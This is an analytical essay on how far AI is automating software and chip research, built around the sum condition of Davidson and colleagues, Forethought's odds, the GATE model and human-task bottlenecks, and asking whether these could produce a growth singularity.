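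Surveys have problems too. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic and found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the company framed the questions. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

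A reliable measure of time saved still wouldn't reveal $f$. Suppose AI does a fraction $f$ of the tasks, with $m$ times the effort people used to put into them, and people spread their freed-up time over the remaining tasks. Research effort is then multiplied by

$$\frac{m^{f}}{(1-f)^{1-f}}$$

Two laboratories could both have sped up their research tenfold, one with AI doing half the research with 50 times the old effort, and the other with AI doing 90% of it with 10 times the old effort. Doubling AI labour again would raise research effort by 41% in the first laboratory and 87% in the second.

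### What the AI companies report

AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, Chan and colleagues report. Anthropic also reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work by itself, with only high-level human supervision, in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this second kind of figure as a standard way to track how much AI research AI does. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, described the 26% as the share that Claude leads.

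The 26% figure is the closest thing to a published $f_S$, but it could be too low or too high. It leaves out work that AI mostly does under closer supervision, some of which belongs in $f_S$. But if Claude mainly leads routine work, the work it leads has less than 26% of the weight.

The trend also covers only five months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extends the trend by more than a year and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that AI will do nearly all of it by the end of that year. These dates would be too early if people hand over the easiest work first.

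OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures activity instead. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' running time for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the human one. The agents' share of the combined time in mid-August was 76% (3.1/4.1), but this may differ from $f_S$ because an agent's hour and a researcher's hour needn't be worth the same. The human total also includes managers and people who build infrastructure, because OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher.

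OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. That fraction is limited evidence of how much planning the agents do, since a decision to abandon a project might take twenty words and the code for the project twenty thousand. The figures on supervision are more useful. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

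Chan and colleagues also quote broader statements. OpenAI says it uses AI assistance in practically all parts of the company. Google says the same of almost all its work on code, technical design and research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". Both statements could be true whether $f_S$ is 0.05 or 0.95.

### Working backwards from faster progress

Another approach is to measure how much faster a company is progressing and infer how much research AI is doing. Anthropic reported that each contributor was merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in July 2026 that under standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree.

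One commenter on Kwa's post argued that if coding used to take half of everyone's time, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before, even instant coding could only double the amount of code produced. So an eightfold increase means that the other work isn't a strict bottleneck, or that much of the extra code has little value. Another commenter gave an example of the second possibility, in which a team can now test many more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

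METR tried to measure progress itself. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

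Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the measured speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether AI caused the speed-up.

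If progress really has doubled, researchers' work must have sped up much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that overall progress comes from both software and bigger training runs, so if only software got faster, it had to speed up by perhaps 2 to 3 times. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour had to speed up by the square of the software figure, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because the faster pace has already used up easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

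A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with an $f_S$ of 0.26. AI would have to put about 3,000 times as much effort into its tasks as humans used to, by the formula above. With an $f_S$ of 0.5, it would need only 50 times as much. Either the speed-up is smaller than Cotra thinks, or AI does much more than 26% of the research.

The first possibility is still open, because people disagree about how large a labour speed-up it takes to double progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an earlier Anthropic estimate that implied a speed-up of around 40x, but suggests that about 5x would be enough.

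### Tests of what AI can do

Tests can show which research tasks AI could take over, but not which ones companies have handed to it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that METR had also timed skilled people on, including new tasks that take far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error training, has driven gains in coding and maths, where a program can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

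The models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Anthropic got a more favourable result when it compared Claude with its researchers at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice of next step matched or beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

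These results are compatible because Claude was choosing the next step in research already under way, while METR's staff judged whether an evaluation was worth having. AI seems able to do much of the work between choosing a question and answering it. If companies let it do that work, $f_S$ could rise well above 0.26 before AI gets good at choosing questions. How far it could rise depends on the weight of choosing questions, which nobody has measured.

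### What AI does in chip research

No chip company has published a figure like Anthropic's 26%, so the evidence on $f_H$ consists of separate achievements in different parts of hardware research. Engineers choose a chip's architecture, such as how many calculating units it has and how much memory sits near them. They design the circuits, lay them out on the silicon and verify that the design works. Hardware research also includes work on manufacturing processes and factory equipment.

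The most famous example is in chip layout. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, which describes the system Google later named AlphaChip. The system learns by trial and error where to put a chip's large blocks, which are mostly memory, so that the wires stay short and uncongested. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months.

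Other researchers disputed this. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt the parts of the method that Google hadn't released. Simulated annealing, a decades-old search technique, usually did better than Google's method, and so did a commercial program. They also found that Google's code started from a rough placement made by another commercial program, and that this improved its results. Kahng later retracted the admiring commentary he had written to accompany the original paper.

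Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues hadn't let the system practise on other chips first, which was the main point of the method, and had used much less computing power than the original. *Nature*, which had published the original AlphaChip paper, investigated the complaints about it and let it stand with an addendum. Google says AlphaChip placed 10 blocks in one of its 2023 AI chips and 25 in the 2024 one, where it made the wires 6.2% shorter than human experts did.

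Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it works at Google. The critics may still be right that older methods can do as well. That would matter for $f_H$, because if ordinary software had already automated the task, AlphaChip didn't take over much human work. In any case, placing blocks is a small part of designing a chip.

Nvidia reported in 2022 that its H100 chip contained nearly 13,000 copies of circuits designed by an AI system. In 2025, Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a Google AI chip, although the usual design software later caught them too. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said the same year that AI had made parts of the company's first chip considerably smaller. He said the human experts usually had the same ideas on their lists, but would have needed another month to get to them.

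In 2026, Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that adapting the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI system now does it overnight on one chip. He also said that AI is a long way from designing chips without people. The start-up Verkor reported in *Design Conductor* (2026) that its agent turned a 219-word description into a complete design for a small processor in 12 hours, including the architecture, verification and layout. But Verkor compared the processor's performance to that of a cheap laptop processor from about 2011. The agent designed it for an academic imitation of a manufacturing process, so no factory could make it as it stands.

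Verification may be the hardest part of design to hand over completely to AI, because a missed mistake is expensive. In 2025, Nvidia researchers tested models on 783 design and verification problems. The best model solved 34% of the code-writing problems on the first attempt, and verification was among the weakest areas for agents. Those models are far behind today's, so the results are better evidence of which tasks are harder than of what AI can do now.

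The best evidence on manufacturing comes from Lam Research, which makes equipment for etching chips. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik and colleagues had engineers and algorithms compete to see which could find the settings for a simulated etching process at the lowest cost. Engineers did better at the start, when they could use experience to rule out bad settings, while algorithms did better at the final fine-tuning. Having an expert start and an algorithm finish cost half as much as using the expert alone.

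There is much less public evidence of AI designing the equipment itself. ASML invested €1.3 billion in the AI company Mistral in 2025 and said it would use Mistral's models in its research, but we can't estimate $f_H$ from a plan to use AI.

### Why chips may lag

AI companies can train models on detailed records of their own research, but the equivalent records for chip research are spread across many companies that guard them from each other. Nvidia trained an assistant called ChipNeMo on its internal documents in 2023, but those documents don't contain TSMC's manufacturing recipes or ASML's lens designs.

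Feedback is also slower in chip manufacturing. An agent can test a change to a training program in minutes, but a change to a manufacturing process needs test wafers, which can take weeks or months to pass through a factory. AI can practise on simulations, as in Lam's study, but only where somebody already understands the process well enough to simulate it.

The work is also more varied than software research. An AI system that places memory blocks brilliantly can't choose a chemical for etching them, so success in one part of the industry may not do much for $f_H$ as a whole. These numbers are invented to show how that works:

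| Part of chip research | Weight | Share AI does | Contribution to $f_H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 0.10 | 10% | 0.010 |
| Circuit design | 0.10 | 30% | 0.030 |
| Layout | 0.10 | 50% | 0.050 |
| Verification | 0.20 | 30% | 0.060 |
| Manufacturing process | 0.30 | 5% | 0.015 |
| Equipment | 0.20 | 5% | 0.010 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.175 |

With these weights, an AI system that did all four kinds of design work would raise $f_H$ to only about 0.53. That might be enough for a joint singularity, depending on the two $r$ values, but a headline about AI designing entire chips would suggest that $f_H$ is close to 1.

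The weights should cover only research labour if $r_H$ already accounts for the need for laboratories and test wafers, as it does in Forethought's estimate. Including that need in the weights as well would count it twice.

### What companies would have to publish

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report the fraction of research contributions that AI produces. To turn that into $f_S$, a company would also have to publish the weight it gives each kind of contribution. OpenAI's six phases would be a reasonable starting point if the company reported how much money and staff time went into each phase before agents took over some of the work. It would also need to report what share of each phase AI now completes without anyone stepping in.

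A company could measure $f_S$ more directly by giving randomly chosen teams twice as much AI labour for the same project, while keeping their staff and experiment compute the same. If those teams finished in 13% less time than the other teams, their research effort would have risen by about 15%, which corresponds to an $f_S$ of 0.2. If they finished in 43% less time, $f_S$ would be about 0.8. The company would have to repeat the experiment every few months because $f_S$ is changing quickly.

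To measure $f_H$, Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the companies that make design software would each have to run the experiment or publish the shares for their own part of the work, along with their research budgets so that the shares can be weighted. They would also need to separate tasks that better AI would speed up from those that conventional design software has done for decades. A manufacturer may be especially reluctant to take part, because competitors could see from a breakdown of its research budget which problems it is working on.

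## Calculating the threshold and comparing the three scenarios

Until now, the sum condition has covered only research on software and chips. AI can also do research in other fields, such as medicine or farming, and ordinary work such as checking invoices. Both make the economy richer, and a richer economy buys more chips. Davidson and colleagues add a term for each. In the notation used so far, the full condition is

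$$f_S\,r_S + f_H\,r_H + f_A\,\frac{r_A}{s} + f_Y > 1$$

Here $f_Y$ is the share of tasks that AI does in producing goods and services. General research means all research except that on AI software and chips. AI does a share $f_A$ of the tasks in general research, and the returns to this research are $r_A$. The labour share, $s$, is the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of machines, buildings and other capital.

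The output term, $f_Y$, describes the economic loop. Suppose the labour share is 60% and AI does a tenth of the work in producing goods and services, so $f_Y$ = 0.1. If AI labour rises by 10%, output at first rises by 0.6 × 0.1 × 10%, or 0.6%. Some of the extra output goes into ordinary machines and buildings, which raise output further. Once these have grown in proportion to output, output is 1% higher, which is $f_Y$ times the rise in AI labour. If companies spend a constant share of output on chips, they also end up with 1% more chips.

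If AI did all the work, a 10% rise in AI labour would lead to 10% more chips, which is just enough to keep growth constant. Any useful automated research on top of that would accelerate growth.

General research has a weaker effect because, as Bloom and colleagues found, ideas in the economy as a whole quickly get harder to find. Their estimate implies an $r_A$ of about 0.3. Dividing this by the labour share accounts for the extra machines and buildings that a more productive economy can afford. With a labour share a little under 0.6, the result is close to the 0.53 that Davidson and colleagues use. The software and hardware terms don't need this adjustment because a better chip multiplies AI labour directly, whereas better wheat farming helps AI only if someone spends the proceeds on chips.

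With an $r_S$ of 1 and an $r_H$ of 5, both based on the historical record, the condition becomes

$$f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A + f_Y > 1$$

Automating 1% of chip research therefore counts as much as automating 5% of software research, 5% of production or about 9% of general research. In a later column in World Commerce Review, the same economists write that automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods, but the condition implies five times. Ten is close to the ratio for general research, so the column may have named the wrong sector.

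### How much automation each scenario needs

The scenarios are easiest to compare if we assume that AI does the same share of tasks in every sector a scenario includes, and none elsewhere. The table shows the share at which growth starts to accelerate. The column for an $r_H$ of 5 uses Davidson and colleagues' values, and the other two columns change only $r_H$.

| What AI automates | $r_H = 5$ | $r_H = 3$ | $r_H = 1$ |
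|---|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chip research only | 20% | 33% | 100% |
| Software and chip research | 17% | 25% | 50% |
| All four sectors | 13% | 18% | 28% |

With an $r_H$ of 5, the threshold depends mostly on chip research. Adding software research to the hardware-only scenario lowers it only from 20% to 17%. With software research alone, full automation exactly reaches the threshold, so growth is steady and would accelerate only if returns were slightly higher.

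In the first three rows, AI does no work outside AI research, so better AI brings in no extra money for chips. The 17% threshold for the joint scenario therefore reflects research alone and would hold even if the chip budget never grew. The 13% threshold, however, depends partly on people spending their higher incomes on chips.

With these values, fully automated chip research scores 5, five times the threshold, so it could accelerate without the software loop. Acceleration would require both loops only if AI did less than a fifth of chip research, or if the returns to chip research were much lower than 5.

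Suppose AI does 80% of software research and 5% of chip research. The software term is 0.8 and the hardware term is 0.25, so neither loop could accelerate alone. The two terms add up to 1.05, which is just enough for a joint singularity.

However, the example is sensitive to the value of $r_H$. If $r_H$ is 3, the total is 0.95, and if it is 1, the total is 0.85, so growth slows in both cases. To reach the threshold, AI would have to do 7% of chip research if $r_H$ is 3, or 20% if it is 1, compared with 4% if it is 5. Automating 5% of general research and production as well would add about 0.08, which is enough to reach the threshold if $r_H$ is 3, but not if it is 1.

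The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how far away the threshold is. If Anthropic's figure of 26% were the right $f_S$ for the whole field, the software term would be 0.26 and chip research would have to supply the other 0.74. That would require an $f_H$ of about 15% at Davidson and colleagues' value of $r_H$, or 25% if $r_H$ is 3. AI might already do 15% of chip research, or only 2%.

Growth could become unusually fast before the economy reaches the threshold. According to the column in World Commerce Review, automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the economy's long-run growth rate. At 8%, the four terms add up to 0.6, so an extra 1% of AI labour eventually leads to another 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. At 12%, the terms add up to 0.9, and the same 1% grows to about 10%. Just above 13%, each round is larger than the one before, and the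 total has no limit.

Like the simpler conditions, all these thresholds assume that human tasks don't become a bottleneck.

### When the singularity arrives

Davidson and colleagues use a simple simulation based on recent trends to turn the condition into dates. Hardware quality starts out improving by 37% a year, while software roughly doubles each year. AI then takes over a fixed share of the tasks in each sector, and the simulation shows how long growth takes to become infinite. The totals in the table come from putting the automation shares into the condition.

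| Software research automated | Every other sector | Total of the four terms | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 1.33 | about 6 |
| 80% | 5% | 1.13 | 16 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.51 | 9 |
| 15% | 15% | 1.13 | 16 |

The six-year result is a joint singularity. Fully automated software research contributes exactly 1, enough for steady growth but not for acceleration. The other sectors supply the remaining 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from the 5% of chip research that AI does. If AI did no work outside software research, there would be no singularity, even though people would still be inventing better chips.

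A higher total doesn't always mean an earlier date, because the condition adds up the strength of the loops without accounting for how fast each one runs. Automating 20% of every sector gives the highest total in the table, but the singularity takes three years longer than with full software automation and 5% elsewhere. This is probably because two thirds of the higher total comes from chip research, and chips start out improving much more slowly than software.

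The result for full software automation is fairly robust to lower returns, because the total starts well above 1. If $r_S$ is 0.85, the value implied by the growth of laboratory headcount, the total is still 1.18. If $r_H$ is also 0.9, as in the pessimistic estimate based on several small corrections, the total drops to 0.97 and growth no longer accelerates. The result for 80% software automation is less robust. Lowering $r_S$ to 0.85 reduces the total to 1.007, even if $r_H$ is still 5. Growth would still accelerate, but so gradually that the singularity could be many decades away.

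### How much the dates depend on investment

The simulated dates also assume unrealistically high rates of investment, though an appendix to the paper presents a slower variant. But the condition for a singularity doesn't depend on the share of output invested. As in Solomonoff's 1985 model, spending less delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it, as long as the spending doesn't stop.

A rough calculation suggests that the technology loops could produce an early date even without a growing chip budget. Suppose AI does all the software research and 5% of the chip research, but nothing else. The number of chips stays constant, companies promptly replace old chips with better ones, and human effort in chip research grows by 7.4% a year. Software initially improves 2.1-fold a year, and hardware quality improves by 37% a year. The $r$ values are the same as in the simulation, and $\lambda$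 is 1.

Because $r_S$ is exactly 1, the extra AI labour from better software just offsets the growing difficulty of software research. Improvements in chips therefore determine how quickly software accelerates. At first, software's growth rate rises by a little over a third each year. Better software also slowly speeds up chip research through the 5% of tasks that AI does. Software is improving about eightfold a year after three years and more than 200-fold a year after five. The growth rates become infinite just before the end of the eighth year.

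So the chip budget may not be the main reason for the early date. The calculation is more sensitive to duplicated effort. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 in both fields and the $r$ values stay the same, every change in the growth rates takes 1/0.6 times as long, and the singularity takes about 13 years. Lowering $\lambda$ doesn't change the thresholds, which depend only on $r$, so they are more reliable than the dates, which also depend on $\lambda$.

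The calculation also leaves out the time needed to manufacture each new generation of chips. This omission matters more as growth speeds up, because a chip that takes months to make can't contribute to a doubling that takes days.

### Forethought's odds

Davidson and colleagues' condition gives a yes or no answer for each set of values, but nobody knows the true values. Forethought's rough probabilities from March 2025 allow for this uncertainty. The table lists them all, including chip production.

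| Loops that AI has fully automated | Probability of acceleration |
|---|---|
| Software | 50% |
| Chip technology | 65% |
| Software and chip technology | 75% |
| Chip production | 80% |
| All three | 90% |

Davidson and colleagues' values give software and chip research a combined score of 6 at full automation, above the threshold of 1. Someone who fully trusted those values would put the probability for the two together near 100%, so Forethought's 75% reflects a lot of doubt about whether historical returns will last.

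These odds don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, and Forethought doesn't estimate how much those obstacles would lower the odds. They also assume full automation, so the chance of a joint singularity by any date depends on how likely companies are to automate the research by then.

Forethought puts the odds of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology combined, and 90% for all three loops. These estimates are lower than they would be if the uncertainties about the loops were independent, because Forethought expects the loops to be strong or weak together. If they were independent, the chance that at least one of software and chip technology could accelerate alone would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.35, or about 83%. The combined odds would be higher still, because the two might accelerate together even if neither could alone. For all three loops, the same calculation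 gives 96.5%.

As a simplified example, suppose $r_S$ and $r_H$ are each equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. If they are independent, their sum is above 1 unless both are low, so the two loops together have a 75% chance of accelerating. If they are always both low or both high, the chance is only 50%, because a high value in one loop never makes up for a low value in the other.

Correlation can also raise the odds of acceleration. For example, each value might be equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, in which case acceleration requires both to be 0.6. The chance of that is 25% if the values are independent and 50% if they always move together. Forethought concludes that correlation makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration at all more plausible.

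All the loops would be weaker if extra intelligence didn't help much with research, and both chip loops would also be weaker if extra compute didn't make AI much more intelligent. But the loops aren't perfectly correlated. Running out of ways to shrink transistors would slow improvements in chip technology without making algorithms harder to improve, and factories could still build more of the existing chips.

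Chip production has the best odds because it depends least on new ideas. In a scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software and chip technology are too weak to produce acceleration on their own, and a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024. It then speeds up until AI progress doubles every few months or faster. A singularity that included factories could therefore still happen later, even if software and chip research failed to produce one.

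### What a model of the whole economy adds

Davidson and colleagues choose the automation shares in advance, and Forethought assumes full automation. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, instead calculates how automation spreads. Investment in chips and research leads to larger training runs, which produce AI that can do more kinds of work. The extra output funds further investment. A hypothetical planner decides how much the world invests each year, balancing consumption now against consumption later.

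The technical paper *GATE* (2025) includes several frictions that the simple condition omits. Better software improves every existing chip at once, but chip research improves only new chips. About 30% of existing chips wear out or become obsolete each year, so older, worse chips remain in use for some time.

Building chips quickly is also expensive. At the model's default settings, expanding the existing stock by a quarter in one year costs about twice as much per chip as it would without supply bottlenecks, and doubling the stock costs ten times as much. The model also limits how good hardware and software can get, and includes tasks that only people can do, which can slow down the rest.

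The underlying returns are about 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, similar to those in the joint model. The hardware figure comes from Davidson's earlier work, which used data on AI chips from 2006 to 2022 and gave a range of 4.3 to 7.1. The two models' agreement on hardware is therefore not independent confirmation.

GATE then makes both values much smaller, because it measures research by spending instead of labour. Under its assumptions, doubling a research budget increases the labour it buys by only about 27%. Doubling the budget therefore produces 1.82 doublings of hardware quality and 0.44 doublings of software quality.

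Research in GATE is funded from output, so every feedback loop has to pass through the wider economy. The model's equations give the threshold if human tasks are not a bottleneck and technology is still far from its limits. When output doubles, people can double their spending on chips and on both kinds of research, which eventually gives 1 + 1.82 + 0.44 = 3.26 doublings of AI labour. For those to double output again, AI would have to do 1/3.26 of the work, or about 31%. This is more than twice the 13% in Davidson and colleagues' condition.

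It also explains why a software-only singularity can't happen in GATE in the way people usually imagine it. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) notes that software could improve by several factors of ten in a year only if the entire economy grew absurdly fast, for example by more than 1,000% a year. This result follows from how research is funded in the model, so it isn't evidence against a software-only singularity. In a real AI company, better software would immediately let the same chips run more AI researchers, without extra income to pay for them.

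### What GATE finds

Even with these frictions, GATE produces very fast growth. Epoch AI reports that the world economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent rate of about 3% a year while AI is automating work. Potlogea and Ho find that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30%, which economists in this field often call "explosive", requires about 50 to 70% automation.

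Potlogea and Ho also added three further obstacles to growth to the model: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors think there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and workers who lose their tasks to AI never move to other ones. With all three, growth is still 12% a year at 40% automation, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

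These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 13% and 17% thresholds. Potlogea and Ho count the tasks AI can do and ask how fast the economy grows at that point, while Davidson and colleagues count the tasks AI actually does and ask whether growth would keep accelerating. An economy past the 13% threshold could still be growing slowly, because acceleration takes time to build up. An economy with a total just below 1 could grow quickly for decades without ever reaching a singularity.

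GATE also cannot test whether growth would become infinite, because its limits on technology rule out infinite growth and it leaves out general research, the $f_A$ term in the condition. According to the technical paper, including general research would make future consumption unlimited for many parameter values, which would make the planner's problem very hard to solve. Leaving it out probably makes the model underestimate growth. Epoch AI points out that the model also errs in the other direction, because it lets AI replace people at physical work without robots or other extra equipment.

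GATE also has the problem that its planner invests far more in AI than anyone does in practice. According to Potlogea and Ho, the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or about 24% of world output. The model's estimate of actual compute spending before 2025 is around $200 billion a year. Accounting for uncertainty and benefits lost to competitors lowers the planner's share to about 15% of world output, which is still far above actual spending.

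Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They also suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may have noticed something the model gets wrong. Unlike any real investor, the planner receives all the benefits of automation, including those that would go to competitors and customers. In the default version, it also knows in advance that full automation is possible.

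The mismatch makes GATE's early dates hard to believe. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI describes such results as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and recommends using the model for the general pattern instead of exact numbers. The general pattern agrees with Davidson and colleagues' condition on one important point, that growth can speed up a great deal while people still do most of the work.

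## Bottlenecks that can break the joint loop

All the thresholds so far assume that enough AI labour can make up for a shortage of anything else. For example, if AI did 17% of the tasks in software and chip research, people would still have to do the other 83% while AI did thousands of times more of its share. Economists who doubt that growth will explode mostly doubt that so much extra work on some tasks could make up for a shortage of work on the others. The AIs doing the research might also run out of computing power to test their ideas, or become so numerous that they get in each other's way.

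### Tasks that AI can't do

If coding takes half the time in a project and people still do the rest, even instant coding only halves the total. The two kinds of work are complements, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how strong this effect is. The thresholds in the last section correspond to a $\sigma$ of 1. Below 1, tasks are complements. At 0.5, they behave like the steps of this project, whose times add up to the total.

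People can ease the bottleneck by moving to the tasks that AI has not automated. If AI does half of all research tasks instantly, the people who used to do them can join the other half, where twice as many people finish the work in half the time. The whole project then takes a quarter as long. This is a fourfold increase in research effort, and extra AI labour cannot raise it further.

With the same $\sigma$, Tadepalli's formula caps research effort at 100 times its original level if AI does 90% of the tasks, and at 10,000 times if it does 99%. Once effort reaches its ceiling, ideas keep getting harder to find, so the growth rate falls. If the number of researchers is fixed, the model therefore has no singularity even when humans permanently do only 1% of the tasks.

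Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links", because total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest one. They find that machines in the United States have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit of better machines came from using them for more tasks. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at their actual pace, Jones and Tonetti calculate that 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared.

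These measurements are rough. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks businesses had automated in each year. They call this step "heroic" and warn that their numbers may change.

In their model of the future, automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation, but growth accelerates slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, after the last weak links disappear. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example of a weak link: computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

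Davidson and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's history fits this answer quite well, since it shows that growth depended on machines taking over new tasks. The disagreement is mainly about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks.

### How fast automation has to be

Suppose AI and people each do half the research tasks and supply equal amounts of labour. If AI labour then grows while the number of people stays the same, the human tasks become a worse bottleneck unless people do a smaller share of them. In Tadepalli's formula, the bottleneck stays equally severe if the ratio of human to automated tasks falls in proportion to

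$$\left(\frac{\text{human labour}}{\text{AI labour}}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

When $\sigma$ is 0.5, this is a square root, so each tenfold rise in AI labour per human requires the ratio to fall by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. The table gives research effort as a multiple of what the humans could do alone.

| AI labour per unit of human labour | Share of tasks AI must do | Research effort | Effort if AI's share stays at 50% |
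|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 76% | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 91% | 61 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 532 | 4.0 |

Effort reaches its ceiling almost immediately if AI's share of the work stays at 50%, but grows nearly as fast as AI labour if that share keeps rising, even though people never stop doing some of the work. A singularity is therefore possible if the human share shrinks towards zero, but not if it stays constant.

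Automation can fall somewhat behind this schedule if the loops are stronger than they need to be. In the earlier worked example, where the two $r$ values add up to 1.3, the ratio needs to fall only about 2.4-fold for each tenfold rise in AI labour. But acceleration brings the deadlines closer together. In that example, AI labour's first tenfold rise takes 3.9 years, the second 2.8 years and the third 2 years. Companies would have almost four years to get from 50% to 76%, but only two to get from 91% to 97%.

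Software research may be on schedule. Tadepalli estimates that better software alone would raise AI labour tenfold in about two and a half years. Over the same period, it would double METR's time horizon about three times. If each doubling automates 60% of the remaining human work, the human share falls about 19-fold, far more than the required 3.2-fold. With the more pessimistic figure of 30%, it falls 3.1-fold, almost exactly the required amount.

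Nobody has comparable figures for chip research, and Chan and colleagues note that there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress. Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, proposes measuring the share of research tasks that AI does in each field, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The first two have received most of the attention so far.

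Better chips could speed up automation, because companies can use them to train more capable models. But a joint loop requires automating human tasks in both chip research and software research. If people permanently kept even a small part of chip research, extra AI labour there would eventually stop helping, and software would have to sustain the acceleration by itself.

### Experiments that need more compute

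Even if AI could do every research task, it would still need compute to test its ideas. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether extra research labour can replace that compute. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. They compared research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute.

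Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. When something gets cheaper, its share of spending usually rises only if it can replace other things people buy. Whitfill and Wu's first version of the model therefore gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means compute and labour replace each other easily.

The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute, and assumes a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a leading model's training run. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from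 zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

If the first version is right, a software-only singularity is possible whenever $r_S$ is above 1. Under the second, it is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible, because it would let even a constant number of human researchers produce an explosion.

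We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of the research and development compute and final training runs used 10%. The ratio of research to training compute would then be nine to one instead of one to three.

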